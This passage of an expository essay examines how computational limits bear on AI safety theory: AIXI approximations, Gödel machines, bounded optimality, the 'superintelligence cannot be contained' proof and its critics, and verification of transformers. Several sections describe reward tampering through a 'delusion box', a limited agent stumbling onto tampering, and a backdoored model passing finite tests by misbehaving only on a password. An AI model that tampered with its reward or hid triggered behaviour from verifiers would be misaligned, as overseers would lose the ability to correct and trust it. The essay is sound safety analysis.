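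$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 2^{100}}{10^{18}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{15} \text{ seconds} \approx 40 \text{ million years}$$

Hardly any useful program fits into 100 bits, about twelve characters of text. *1K ZX Chess*, a famously small program from 1982 that played chess by most of its rules, took 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits. There are about $10^{1{,}618}$ programs of that length.

The 40 million years also exclude the search for proofs, which takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, but even if a 200-bit proof were enough, the search would take about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years before the first action. Hutter had also found a method that avoids the factor $2^l$ on each decision, but the fixed amount of computation it needs at the start is even larger.

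### An approximation that ran on a workstation

Veness and colleagues kept the structure of AIXI but replaced both of its computationally demanding parts. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of the possible futures instead of adding up all of them. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models called *prediction suffix trees*. These predict the next bit of input from the most recent bits, up to 96 in these experiments.

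The second change still leaves too many models to average one by one. With 32 bits of context there are more than $2^{2^{31}}$ such trees, far more than the $2^{100}$ programs in the example above. But the trees share branches, and a method called *context tree weighting* uses this to average the predictions of all of them exactly, favouring simple trees. The work per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. This shared structure made the computation feasible, which faster hardware alone could not have done.

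The agent had to learn nine games from experience, without being given the rules. In the game Tiger, for example, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening for the tiger loses 1 point and identifies the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the door reported to be safe loses 6.5 points on average after one report but gains about 6.7 after two matching reports, so the agent does better if it listens more than once.

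All the experiments ran on one workstation with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent came close to optimal play in the eight smaller games, six of which are listed here:

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger (the agent must also stand up first) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
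| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Building a search tree made a large difference in only one game, Extended Tiger. The agent earned 3.97 per cycle there, while a simpler planner that ran the same number of simulations without a tree lost 0.97. The two planners did about equally well in most of the others, which Veness and colleagues attribute to their modest choice of games.

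The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

These are toy problems, and half a million cycles is a lot of practice for tic-tac-toe. The agent is guaranteed to predict well only if some tree in its set predicts the environment well, which Veness and colleagues thought was unrealistic to expect for images or sound. They also had to make the agent explore at random, because the automatic exploration in AIXI's formula works only with a horizon far longer than they could compute.

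### The Gödel machine and the price of a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another use of proofs in 2003. His *Gödel machine* is a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary method of choosing actions, along with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. While one part of the program acts, another searches for a proof that a rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the search finds such a proof, the program makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

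AIXItl completes its whole proof search before it acts, whereas a Gödel machine can act while it searches. A Gödel machine could even start with AIXItl as its initial program and replace it later. But until it finds its first proof, it performs no better than its initial program, and the search takes computing time from that program. If it tries proofs in order of length and checks $10^{18}$ of them per second, checking all 100-bit strings takes about 40,000 years. Most improvements would be worthless by then. Better search methods could shorten this a lot, and how much they can do so is the question about short proofs that Gödel asked von Neumann in 1956. Even with unlimited time, the machine would have to pass up real improvements whose benefit can't be proved from its axioms.

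Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, presented by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, also modifies its own code, but it evaluates the changes with programming tests instead of proofs. Testing takes much less computation than proving, but it doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement, because a change can raise the test scores and still do harm elsewhere.

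### Optimal for a given machine

A different approach is to include the limits in the definition of good behaviour. The economist Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s on that people and firms don't have the time or the mental capacity to find the best option. Instead they often *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, as a house seller might accept the first offer above a certain price. Simon called the study of such decision-makers *bounded rationality*. It describes many real decisions well, but Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it did not produce a general account of how to design an agent.

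They proposed one. Take a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs it can run, and a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with a probability for each. Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average score when program $l$ runs on $M$ in those environments. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The important choice is to maximise over programs rather than actions. Maximising over actions requires the best move in every position, and no program may be able to find it in time. A chess program that searched to the end of the game would choose perfect moves, but it would lose every tournament game on time. Russell and Subramanian distinguish *feasible* behaviour, which some program on the machine can produce in time, from behaviour that is merely computable.

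One of their examples has three decision methods. On a standard machine they take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points on average. Now add a deadline of 6 seconds, and compare that machine with one half as fast and one twice as fast:

| Method | Average score if on time | Half speed | Standard | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | **4 s** | 2 s | 1 s |
| B | 0.5 | 10 s | **5 s** | 2.5 s |
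| C | 0.7 | 14 s | 7 s | **3.5 s** |

With a known deadline, the best program runs the best single method that finishes in time (in bold). So A is optimal on the slow machine, B on the standard one and C on the fast one. On the slow machine, C would find a better action than A, but it would finish ten seconds after A and eight seconds after the deadline.

When the deadline is uncertain, running a quick method first and a slower one afterwards can help. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at random intervals. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of methods scored about 7% higher than the best single method on the same hardware.

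The definition ensures that a computer of the given size could run the best program, but that program can be hard to find, since a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ different programs. Russell and Subramanian could construct the best program only in simple cases such as the mail sorter, where they had a short list of methods to arrange. For harder cases they proposed a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, on all sufficiently difficult problems, it does at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine.

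### Which safety conclusions carry over

AIXI's formula adds up the numbers the agent receives as reward, no matter what caused them. If the agent can take control of the device that sends the numbers, it may get more reward that way than by doing its job. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined four agents modelled on AIXI, each with a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own inputs. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward and from then on care only about its survival. An agent designed to gain knowledge would have no use for the box, because it would learn nothing from inputs it made up.

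Hutter had been less worried about this form of tampering. He expected any sufficiently intelligent agent to manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but thought AIXI would probably not hack its own reward signal where that signal serves its survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. Both views can be right. Under the formula, a shorter life counts against tampering, but an agent that can tamper and still protect itself does better by tampering.

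None of this requires unlimited computation. Suppose honest work earns 1 per cycle, while tampering earns nothing for five cycles and then 10 per cycle. Over $m$ cycles, work earns $m$ and tampering earns $10(m-5)$, so tampering is better for any horizon of six cycles or more. An agent that knows this and looks ten cycles ahead will tamper, because tampering earns 50 and work earns 10. One that looks four cycles ahead, as the Pacman agent did, will keep working. But if that agent completes the first two steps of tampering while exploring at random, only three are left. Its four-cycle plan now earns 10 for tampering and 4 for working, so it continues tampering.

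A limited agent may therefore behave well only because it can't plan far enough ahead to find an incentive to misbehave. The objective creates this incentive, and a longer search or an accidental experience can lead the agent to discover it and act on it. A developer who relies on the agent's short planning horizon has to repeat the safety analysis whenever the agent gets more computation.

The argument assumes that the agent plans to maximise its reward. AIXI does so by definition, but a system trained with rewards may not. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer uses the utility function to compare programs, and the program that scores highest may contain no representation of that function. Alex Turner similarly argued in 2022 that although rewards change a system during reinforcement learning, it doesn't follow that the system will seek rewards. The tampering result therefore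 applies to limited agents that plan for reward. Other trained systems might tamper too, but that has to be tested.

Some results about AIXI, such as the heaven-and-hell example, also apply to agents with limited computation, because they hold for every agent. More computation doesn't help an agent that lacks the information it needs. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, then stops for good before it can learn to recharge. An agent that may make irreversible mistakes needs built-in knowledge or outside protection, however intelligent it is.

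Other conclusions do depend on unlimited computation. AIXI could read messages encrypted with RSA, because a short program can find the prime factors of the key and the formula doesn't account for how long that takes. Hutter says no practical amount of preparation time would allow AIXItl to do the same. AIXI therefore doesn't show that a real system could break any encryption.

Computing limits sometimes reverse a result about perfectly rational agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. If perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in the last one because there is no future cooperation to protect. For the same reason they defect in round 99, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that near-complete cooperation can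 be stable if the players are finite automata that are not too large. In the simplest case, an automaton with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to defect. A theorem about ideal players may therefore predict the opposite of how real AI systems will treat each other.

AIXI's difficulty representing itself falls somewhere in between. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it can't consider itself part of its environment. Some writers on safety conclude that such an agent could not properly anticipate damage to its own hardware. Limiting the programs' length and running time doesn't solve this by itself, because averaging over all environment models of $l$ bits and $t$ steps takes about $2^l$ times $t$ steps, which makes the agent too slow to appear among its own models. But an agent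 doesn't need an exact copy of itself to learn that it stops working when its battery runs out. Genewein and colleagues also report that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

### The case for idealised models and the case against

Hutter argues that AIXI reduces the problem of AI to computational questions, and that a formal theory is often a big step forward even if nobody can compute its answers. AIXI lets researchers study how much an agent can learn from its data separately from how long the learning takes. It also sets the upper limit on the measure of intelligence used by Genewein and colleagues, which is average reward over all computable tasks. They think the theory gives some support to today's methods, because training a large network to predict text resembles a limited version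 of Solomonoff's prediction. They call this argument incomplete and inconclusive, and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main force behind modern AI.

Russell and Subramanian object that a design that would be perfect with unlimited time may be a poor starting point for a real one. They admit they can't prove this, but chess is an example in their favor, since Shannon's program needed an evaluation function and a perfect player doesn't. Hutter himself suggests that intelligence may depend on a large body of information accumulated through evolution, in which case no short formula would lead to an efficient program.

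For safety, AIXI is most useful for finding faults in an objective. If an agent with unlimited computation would tamper with its reward, faster computers won't remove the problem, so the designer has to change what the agent maximises or what it can reach. AIXI is much less useful for showing that a real system is safe. An objective that is harmless when AIXI pursues it could still lead to accidents when a limited agent does, because the limited agent makes mistakes that AIXI would not, like those of the Pacman agent in its empty corridors.

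## The proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

AIXI is an example of what an agent could do with unlimited computation. Some writers on AI safety start from what no amount of computation can do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. They had circulated the argument in a 2016 preprint with the same title, but it reached the newspapers only after the journal version appeared, helped by a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is short and correct, but people dispute whether it applies to any system that somebody would build.

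### From a harm checker to a halting checker

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Blocking every action would prevent harm but wouldn't meet this definition.

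The control strategy needs a procedure, Harm, that predicts whether a run will do harm:

```
Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D):  block R(D)
    else:           allow R(D)
```

To show that no such procedure can work for every program, they construct a program that takes another program T and an input I:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is any action that harms people and takes a finite time. T only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so running T harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs forever. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem:

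```
Halts(T, I):
    return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

The test never runs HaltHarm, so it is harmless. But no program can decide halting for all programs, so no program can do what Harm is supposed to do. The argument is Rice's theorem with "harms humans" as the property. The proof makes no assumption about how Harm works, so it doesn't depend on Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that Harm would have to simulate R(D).

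So far the result is about the set of all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can be any input such a machine accepts, and that R has at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

This is the weakest step. A system that *can* run any program doesn't have to run every program it receives, let alone harm people afterwards. The reduction works with one fixed R only if R accepts any T and I, runs T to the end however long it takes, and then does harm, which would make R obviously dangerous even without the theorem.

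### A checker that errs on the safe side

The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, is always right and handles every program, but it still allows for one that never lets a harmful program through. Suppose Control blocks every program that it can't prove harmless within an hour. If its proofs are sound, the only mistake it can make is to block a harmless program. For example, it might block HaltHarm with some T that runs forever, because it is hard to prove that T never halts. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes this kind of mistake.

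In their preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the journal version, they call "total containment" impossible in principle and add that, at best, we will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is right if the rate includes false alarms, but all the errors can be false alarms. They go too far when they conclude that mathematics limits our ability to use one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another, because a checker can guarantee this by blocking enough programs. The theorem limits how many harmless programs such a checker can allow, but it doesn't establish whether the blocked ones would be useful.

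In the press release, co-author Iyad Rahwan worried that a containment algorithm might get stuck, leaving people unable to tell whether it was still analysing the threat. A deadline solves this, provided that the system stays blocked if the algorithm hasn't answered in time.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for *arbitrary* programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Roman Yampolskiy, who is very pessimistic about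 controlling advanced AI, had made the same point about the preprint in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

CSER also mentions operating systems that engineers have proved correct. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the code meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such methods work only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. But C is also Turing-complete in the usual loose sense, and programmers can use an unrestricted language to write a program with a structure that suits proof.

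The proof assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, but CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that, by that standard, people could also run any program, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Today's coding agents do run programs that they or their users have just written, so developers aren't building agents with the restriction CSER describes. But developers can stop each program after a fixed time and limit what it can access.

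CSER claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the *busy beaver*, the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts, among all machines with the same number of states. They reported that the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would halt. They thought a superintelligence would be harder to check than these. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state cases, even though the general problem is undecidable. Its computer-verified proof confirmed that the best known machine was the busy beaver. However, whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra halts depends on a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians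 don't know how to solve. Antihydra turned up in a systematic search of small machines, and nobody designed it to be unpredictable.

CSER's reply shows that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular AI system, but doing so may still be beyond anyone's ability. The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind, while training sets a language model's billions of weights without giving them a structure that would make a proof easier. CSER acknowledges that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

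### With a deadline, the difficulty moves to the inputs

Real computers also have finite memory, so it is decidable in principle whether one will ever take a specified harmful action. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, respond that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would need an even bigger one to check it. For a machine without outside input, however, the check is infeasible because it takes too many steps, not because the checker needs too much memory.

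A time limit helps much more. If a system will run for at most $T$ steps on a known input, a checker can run a copy in isolation for $T$ steps and see what it does. This takes about as much computation as the real run, so checking a one-day run takes about a day. The check also works for HaltHarm, because the checker only has to see whether the program reaches its second line within $T$ steps.

However, we usually don't know the input beforehand. With $L$ bits of input there are $2^L$ possibilities, and checking them all takes up to

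$$T \cdot 2^L$$

steps. If the input is a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{500}$ prompts. Even an Earth-sized computer working at Bremermann's limit could not list them. For a system with a deadline, the main obstacle is therefore the number of possible inputs, and the halting problem has nothing to do with it.

The copy also runs without the outside world, so a checker can determine whether a program sends a certain message, but not what the recipient will do. The procedure Harm hides this difficulty because it is defined as if harm were a property of the program's run. To make the question decidable, somebody has to specify which outputs or machine states count as harmful.

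### The checker has limited time too

Simulating $T$ steps takes $T$ steps, but perhaps a clever checker could predict the result much sooner. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no checker can do this for every program. Their checker A receives a program, an input and a limit $T$, and returns "halts within T", "does not halt within T" or "don't know". They call it *accurate* if it is never wrong when it gives a definite answer, and *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. In slightly simplified form, their difficult program is:

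```
Contrary(P):
    if A(P, P, T) = "does not halt within T":  stop
    else:  loop forever
```

Suppose Contrary runs on its own text. If A returns "does not halt within T" after $t$ steps, Contrary stops after $t + c$ steps, where $c$ is the small, fixed number of steps it needs in addition to running A. If $t + c$ is less than $T$, Contrary has halted in time and A was wrong. If A instead returns "halts within T", Contrary loops forever, so A was wrong. An accurate checker that finishes in fewer than $T - c$ steps must therefore return "don't know". If $T$ is a billion and $c$ is 20, this applies to any accurate checker that finishes in fewer than 999,999,980 steps.

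A checker that takes longer than $T$ steps avoids this problem, because the $T$ steps have already passed when it returns "does not halt within $T$", so its answer is correct. An accurate checker therefore can't answer this case much faster than by simulating the program. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses the same idea.

People who trust A can solve the case in a few lines. Contrary stops only if A has returned "does not halt within $T$", and if A is right, Contrary didn't stop within $T$. From this, Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no accurate and trusted system can reason at a human level, which they define as solving every case that a human can provably solve. But the proof doesn't require anything specifically human. A second program that assumes A is accurate can give the same proof, though it will have a difficult program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan similarly observe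 that adding the missing answer to A produces a new checker with a new counterexample.

The paper also proves a version about harm. In outline, a program runs the checker on itself to test whether it is harmless. It enters a harmful state if the checker answers yes, and otherwise stops. An accurate checker can't answer yes, because that answer would make the program harmful. The program therefore never does harm, but the checker can never certify it. If the program stays blocked when the checker answers "don't know", that is one more false alarm.

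Panigrahy and Sharan describe these results as worst-case and accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. Their counterexamples are all programs that call the checker, which they think may not be implausible for a general-purpose system. An agent that can run code could run its checker if it had a copy. But it would have to finish running the copy before doing the opposite of what the checker predicts, which it can't do if the checker needs more computation than the agent has. Giving the checker more computation than the system it checks therefore removes this counterexample, though the system may be hard to check for other reasons.

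### Looking for a bad input to a transformer

One forward pass of a transformer always finishes, so the safety question for a single pass is whether any input leads to a forbidden output. Theorists study a simple version in which a network either accepts or rejects each text, and they ask whether it accepts any. If accepting stands for revealing a password, a proof that the network accepts no text shows that no prompt can make it reveal the password.

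The answer depends mainly on how long the text may be and how precisely the network can store numbers. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange analyze several settings in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin resolve a case with fixed precision in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), and *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) adds one with limited input length.

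| Length of input | Number precision | Can a program decide whether any input is accepted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Grows with the input | No, undecidable | *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* |
| Unlimited | Fixed | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Up to a stated limit | Finite | Yes, but proving that there is none is co-NP-complete | *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* |

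EXPSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the input length $n$, which may take doubly exponential time, on the order of $2^{2^n}$ steps. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. A problem is in co-NP if a "no" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, as a "yes" answer can for problems in NP. An example is the question of whether every prompt fails to reveal the password. Anyone can quickly confirm that one particular prompt reveals it, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none does.

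Undecidability doesn't require a large network. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* cites a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues for networks with only two layers, again with inputs of unlimited length. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds the same pattern for state space models, a rival type of network. The problem is undecidable in general but becomes decidable under either of two practical restrictions, one of which is storing numbers with a fixed number of bits.

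Bergsträßer and colleagues prove their result with small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. In one example, the text must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a symbol after each, and only certain symbols may follow one another. With $n$ binary digits, the list has $2^n$ entries, while the network that checks it grows only polynomially with $n$. These entries can serve as the tape of a Turing machine, and the network can be built to accept only texts that spell out an entire run of that machine. The shortest accepted text can then have a length on the order of $2^{2^n}$, which is about $10^{308}$ symbols for $n = 10$.

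No deployed model could read such a text, because it would not fit in a context window of a million tokens. The result assumes realistic arithmetic but unlimited input. The last row of the table is much closer to a deployed model. There the problem is decidable, and trying every input takes exponential instead of doubly exponential time. This hardly helps in practice, since there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible windows, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method works for all such networks.

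That leaves open whether a particular network is hard to verify. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a similar problem is NP-complete for a simpler kind of network. In the same paper, they proved safety properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons, although some proofs took hours. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model with billions of weights.

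The containment theorem still appears in arguments about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites it to argue that monitoring a system while it runs can't guarantee alignment in general. The paper also cites results that verifying alignment is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for Turing-complete ones, but acknowledges that these are general worst-case results. Only the NP-hardness results are relevant to a deployed model with a fixed context window and precision, and they don't rule out a proof that the model is aligned.

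### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no single program can verify every possible AI. They propose that developers instead build systems from parts they have already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Above all, they want a guarantee that every system will halt.

A single forward pass meets this condition, but an agent that runs a model in a loop may not, because the model might never produce the output that ends the loop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 ($2^5$) final states, so that specialists can examine each one. They also argue for a tractable limit, such as $2^{80}$ steps, rather than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ that follows from one megabit of memory.

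A limit of $2^{80}$ steps allows about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ steps, which a large supercomputer running $10^{18}$ steps a second would take two weeks to complete. If each step is one arithmetic operation, a model with 100 billion weights could write about six trillion tokens within this limit, so a system can do a great deal of harm before it has to stop. But the same number of steps allows little exhaustive testing. It covers $2^{40}$ inputs with $2^{40}$ operations each, which for the same model means trying every input of five characters and letting the model write about five tokens in reply to each.

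Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Suppose a program receives a number $n$, runs some program T for $n$ steps, does harm if T has halted, and otherwise stops. This program always halts, but deciding whether it does harm for *some* $n$ means deciding whether T ever halts, which is the halting problem. If the input is at most $L$ bits, as in their neural network example, there are only finitely many cases to check, so the question is decidable.

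A more practical part of the proposal by Melo and colleagues checks only the outputs that the model produces, instead of testing all inputs. A *judge* function examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The model has to halt, or the judge has no output to examine. This method guarantees that no rejected output gets through, whatever the model does, but a harmful output can still get through if the judge fails to reject it. They consider defining the judge the main difficulty. They also warn that judging single outputs doesn't guarantee anything about an agent that acts in a loop, which could, for example, divide a harmful program into pieces that each look innocent.

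### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and a single deployed system

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues against Melo and colleagues that finiteness doesn't make verification possible. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all *finite structures*. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with specified relations between them, such as a set of towns and the roads that connect them.

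The proof encodes the run of a Turing machine M as a grid, with one row for each time step and one column for each tape cell. A logical statement can require that the first row shows M's starting position, that each row follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M halts in some row. If M halts, its run fits into a finite grid where the statement is true, but if M runs forever, the statement is false in every finite structure. A program that could decide whether a statement holds in all finite structures could therefore solve the halting problem by checking whether the negation of this statement holds in all of them.

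Each structure in this argument can be checked individually, but the problem is undecidable because there is no largest structure, just as there was no largest $n$ in the example above. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that certifying safety for one fixed finite structure is decidable, and applies the theorem to a certificate that must hold for all possible finite hardware configurations.

That premise doesn't fit a single deployed system, which runs on particular hardware with a fixed amount of memory. Even a certificate for every machine with up to a terabyte of memory would cover only finitely many configurations. The problem becomes undecidable only if the certificate has to cover machines of any size.

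Gumbau Mezquita wants such a broad certificate because a general AI might modify itself, and nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will still be safe after its next modification. This is again a theorem about all programs. A model with frozen weights doesn't rewrite itself, and its developer can check each new version before release. He objects that a new version may already be acting while the check is running, but this happens only if somebody lets it act before the check is finished. One option he lists is to stop the system until then, though this causes delay. An agent that keeps notes for itself can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. The notes are additional input of limited size, so they increase the number of cases to check but don't make the problem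 undecidable.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard to check, giving chess on the ordinary board as an example. But hardness describes how the computation required grows across a family of problems, and the ordinary board is a single problem. John Michael Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on boards of any size requires exponential time in the worst case, yet Schaeffer's team solved it on the standard board. Gumbau Mezquita further states that, if P differs from PSPACE, some of these checks have no method faster than exponential. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, so there could still be methods slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

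Another of his theorems is more relevant to real systems. Suppose a verifier judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of test inputs, and approves it if it passes them all. He constructs a system that behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and incorrectly on all others, so the verifier approves it. If the verifier later adds more tests, a modified system can pass those too. The argument also works when the number of possible inputs is finite but very large. A million test prompts are a negligible share of $10^{500}$ possible prompts, and a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password will almost certainly pass.

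Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in extending this conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time. He argues that such a verifier can examine only finitely many cases, but it can also examine the code. For example, a half-page proof shows that Euclid's method for finding common factors works for all of the infinitely many pairs of numbers it covers. Nobody has such proofs for large neural networks, so developers have to rely mostly on tests. Gumbau Mezquita himself concludes that whether a particular deployed system ever fails in this way is an empirical question.

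## One forward pass: how much step-by-step computation a fixed depth allows

A large language model performs the same number of successive steps in each forward pass, whatever the question, and that number is easy to count. Two different arguments start from this fact. One concludes that AI agents can't carry out or check tasks above a certain difficulty. The other is a safety argument that a model which can't reason for long within one pass has to write its reasoning down, where people can read it.

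### The same steps for every question

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) counted the arithmetic operations that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, performs on a 17-token prompt. The total was 109,243,372,873, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra puzzle. This matches the rule of thumb of two operations per weight for each token, since the model has about 3.2 billion weights and $2 \times 3.2 \times 10^9 \times 17 \approx 1.09 \times 10^{11}$.

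Most of these operations can happen at the same time. Within a layer, the hardware can process all 17 positions at once, because no position depends on another position's result from the same layer. The layers have to run one after another, so the number of layers, called the network's *depth*, limits how many steps can build on each other. A longer prompt increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

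### Constant-depth circuits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input gets longer. They translated the transformer into a *circuit*, a loop-free network of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Their circuits use *threshold gates*, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at least 3" gate outputs 1 on the input 110011.

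A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in $n$ and a depth that stays fixed as $n$ grows. In *uniform* TC⁰, a single program must be able to print the circuit for any $n$, using memory proportional to $\log n$. Without this condition, the class would include undecidable problems, because the circuit for length $n$ could output a built-in bit recording whether the $n$th Turing machine halts.

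Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if each number in a transformer has at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens, the transformer can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers of real models fit this assumption well.

The proof replaces the parts of the network with circuits. The network's width is fixed, so the list of numbers at one position has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$. That list can take at most

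$$2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$$

values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of it with a lookup table that has one gate per row and a few more to combine the rows. With 1,000 tokens and 20 bits, the table has about a million rows, or $n^2$. This takes care of everything a layer does at a single position.

Attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different positions, also has to add up $n$ numbers. Threshold gates can count, and a known method uses them to add $n$ such numbers in constant depth, whereas adding in pairs would take $\log_2 n$ rounds. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, as does a fixed stack of layers. The last part of the proof shows that a program with logarithmic memory can print all these circuits.

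If a problem lies outside uniform TC⁰, no single pass can solve it for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's candidates for such problems include SAT, planning a sequence of actions, and deciding whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given sentence. But nobody has proved that these problems lie outside the class. For SAT, this would require a proof that uniform TC⁰ differs from NP, and for the grammar problem, a proof that it differs from P. Nearly all theorists believe that uniform TC⁰ differs from both classes, but neither claim has been proved.

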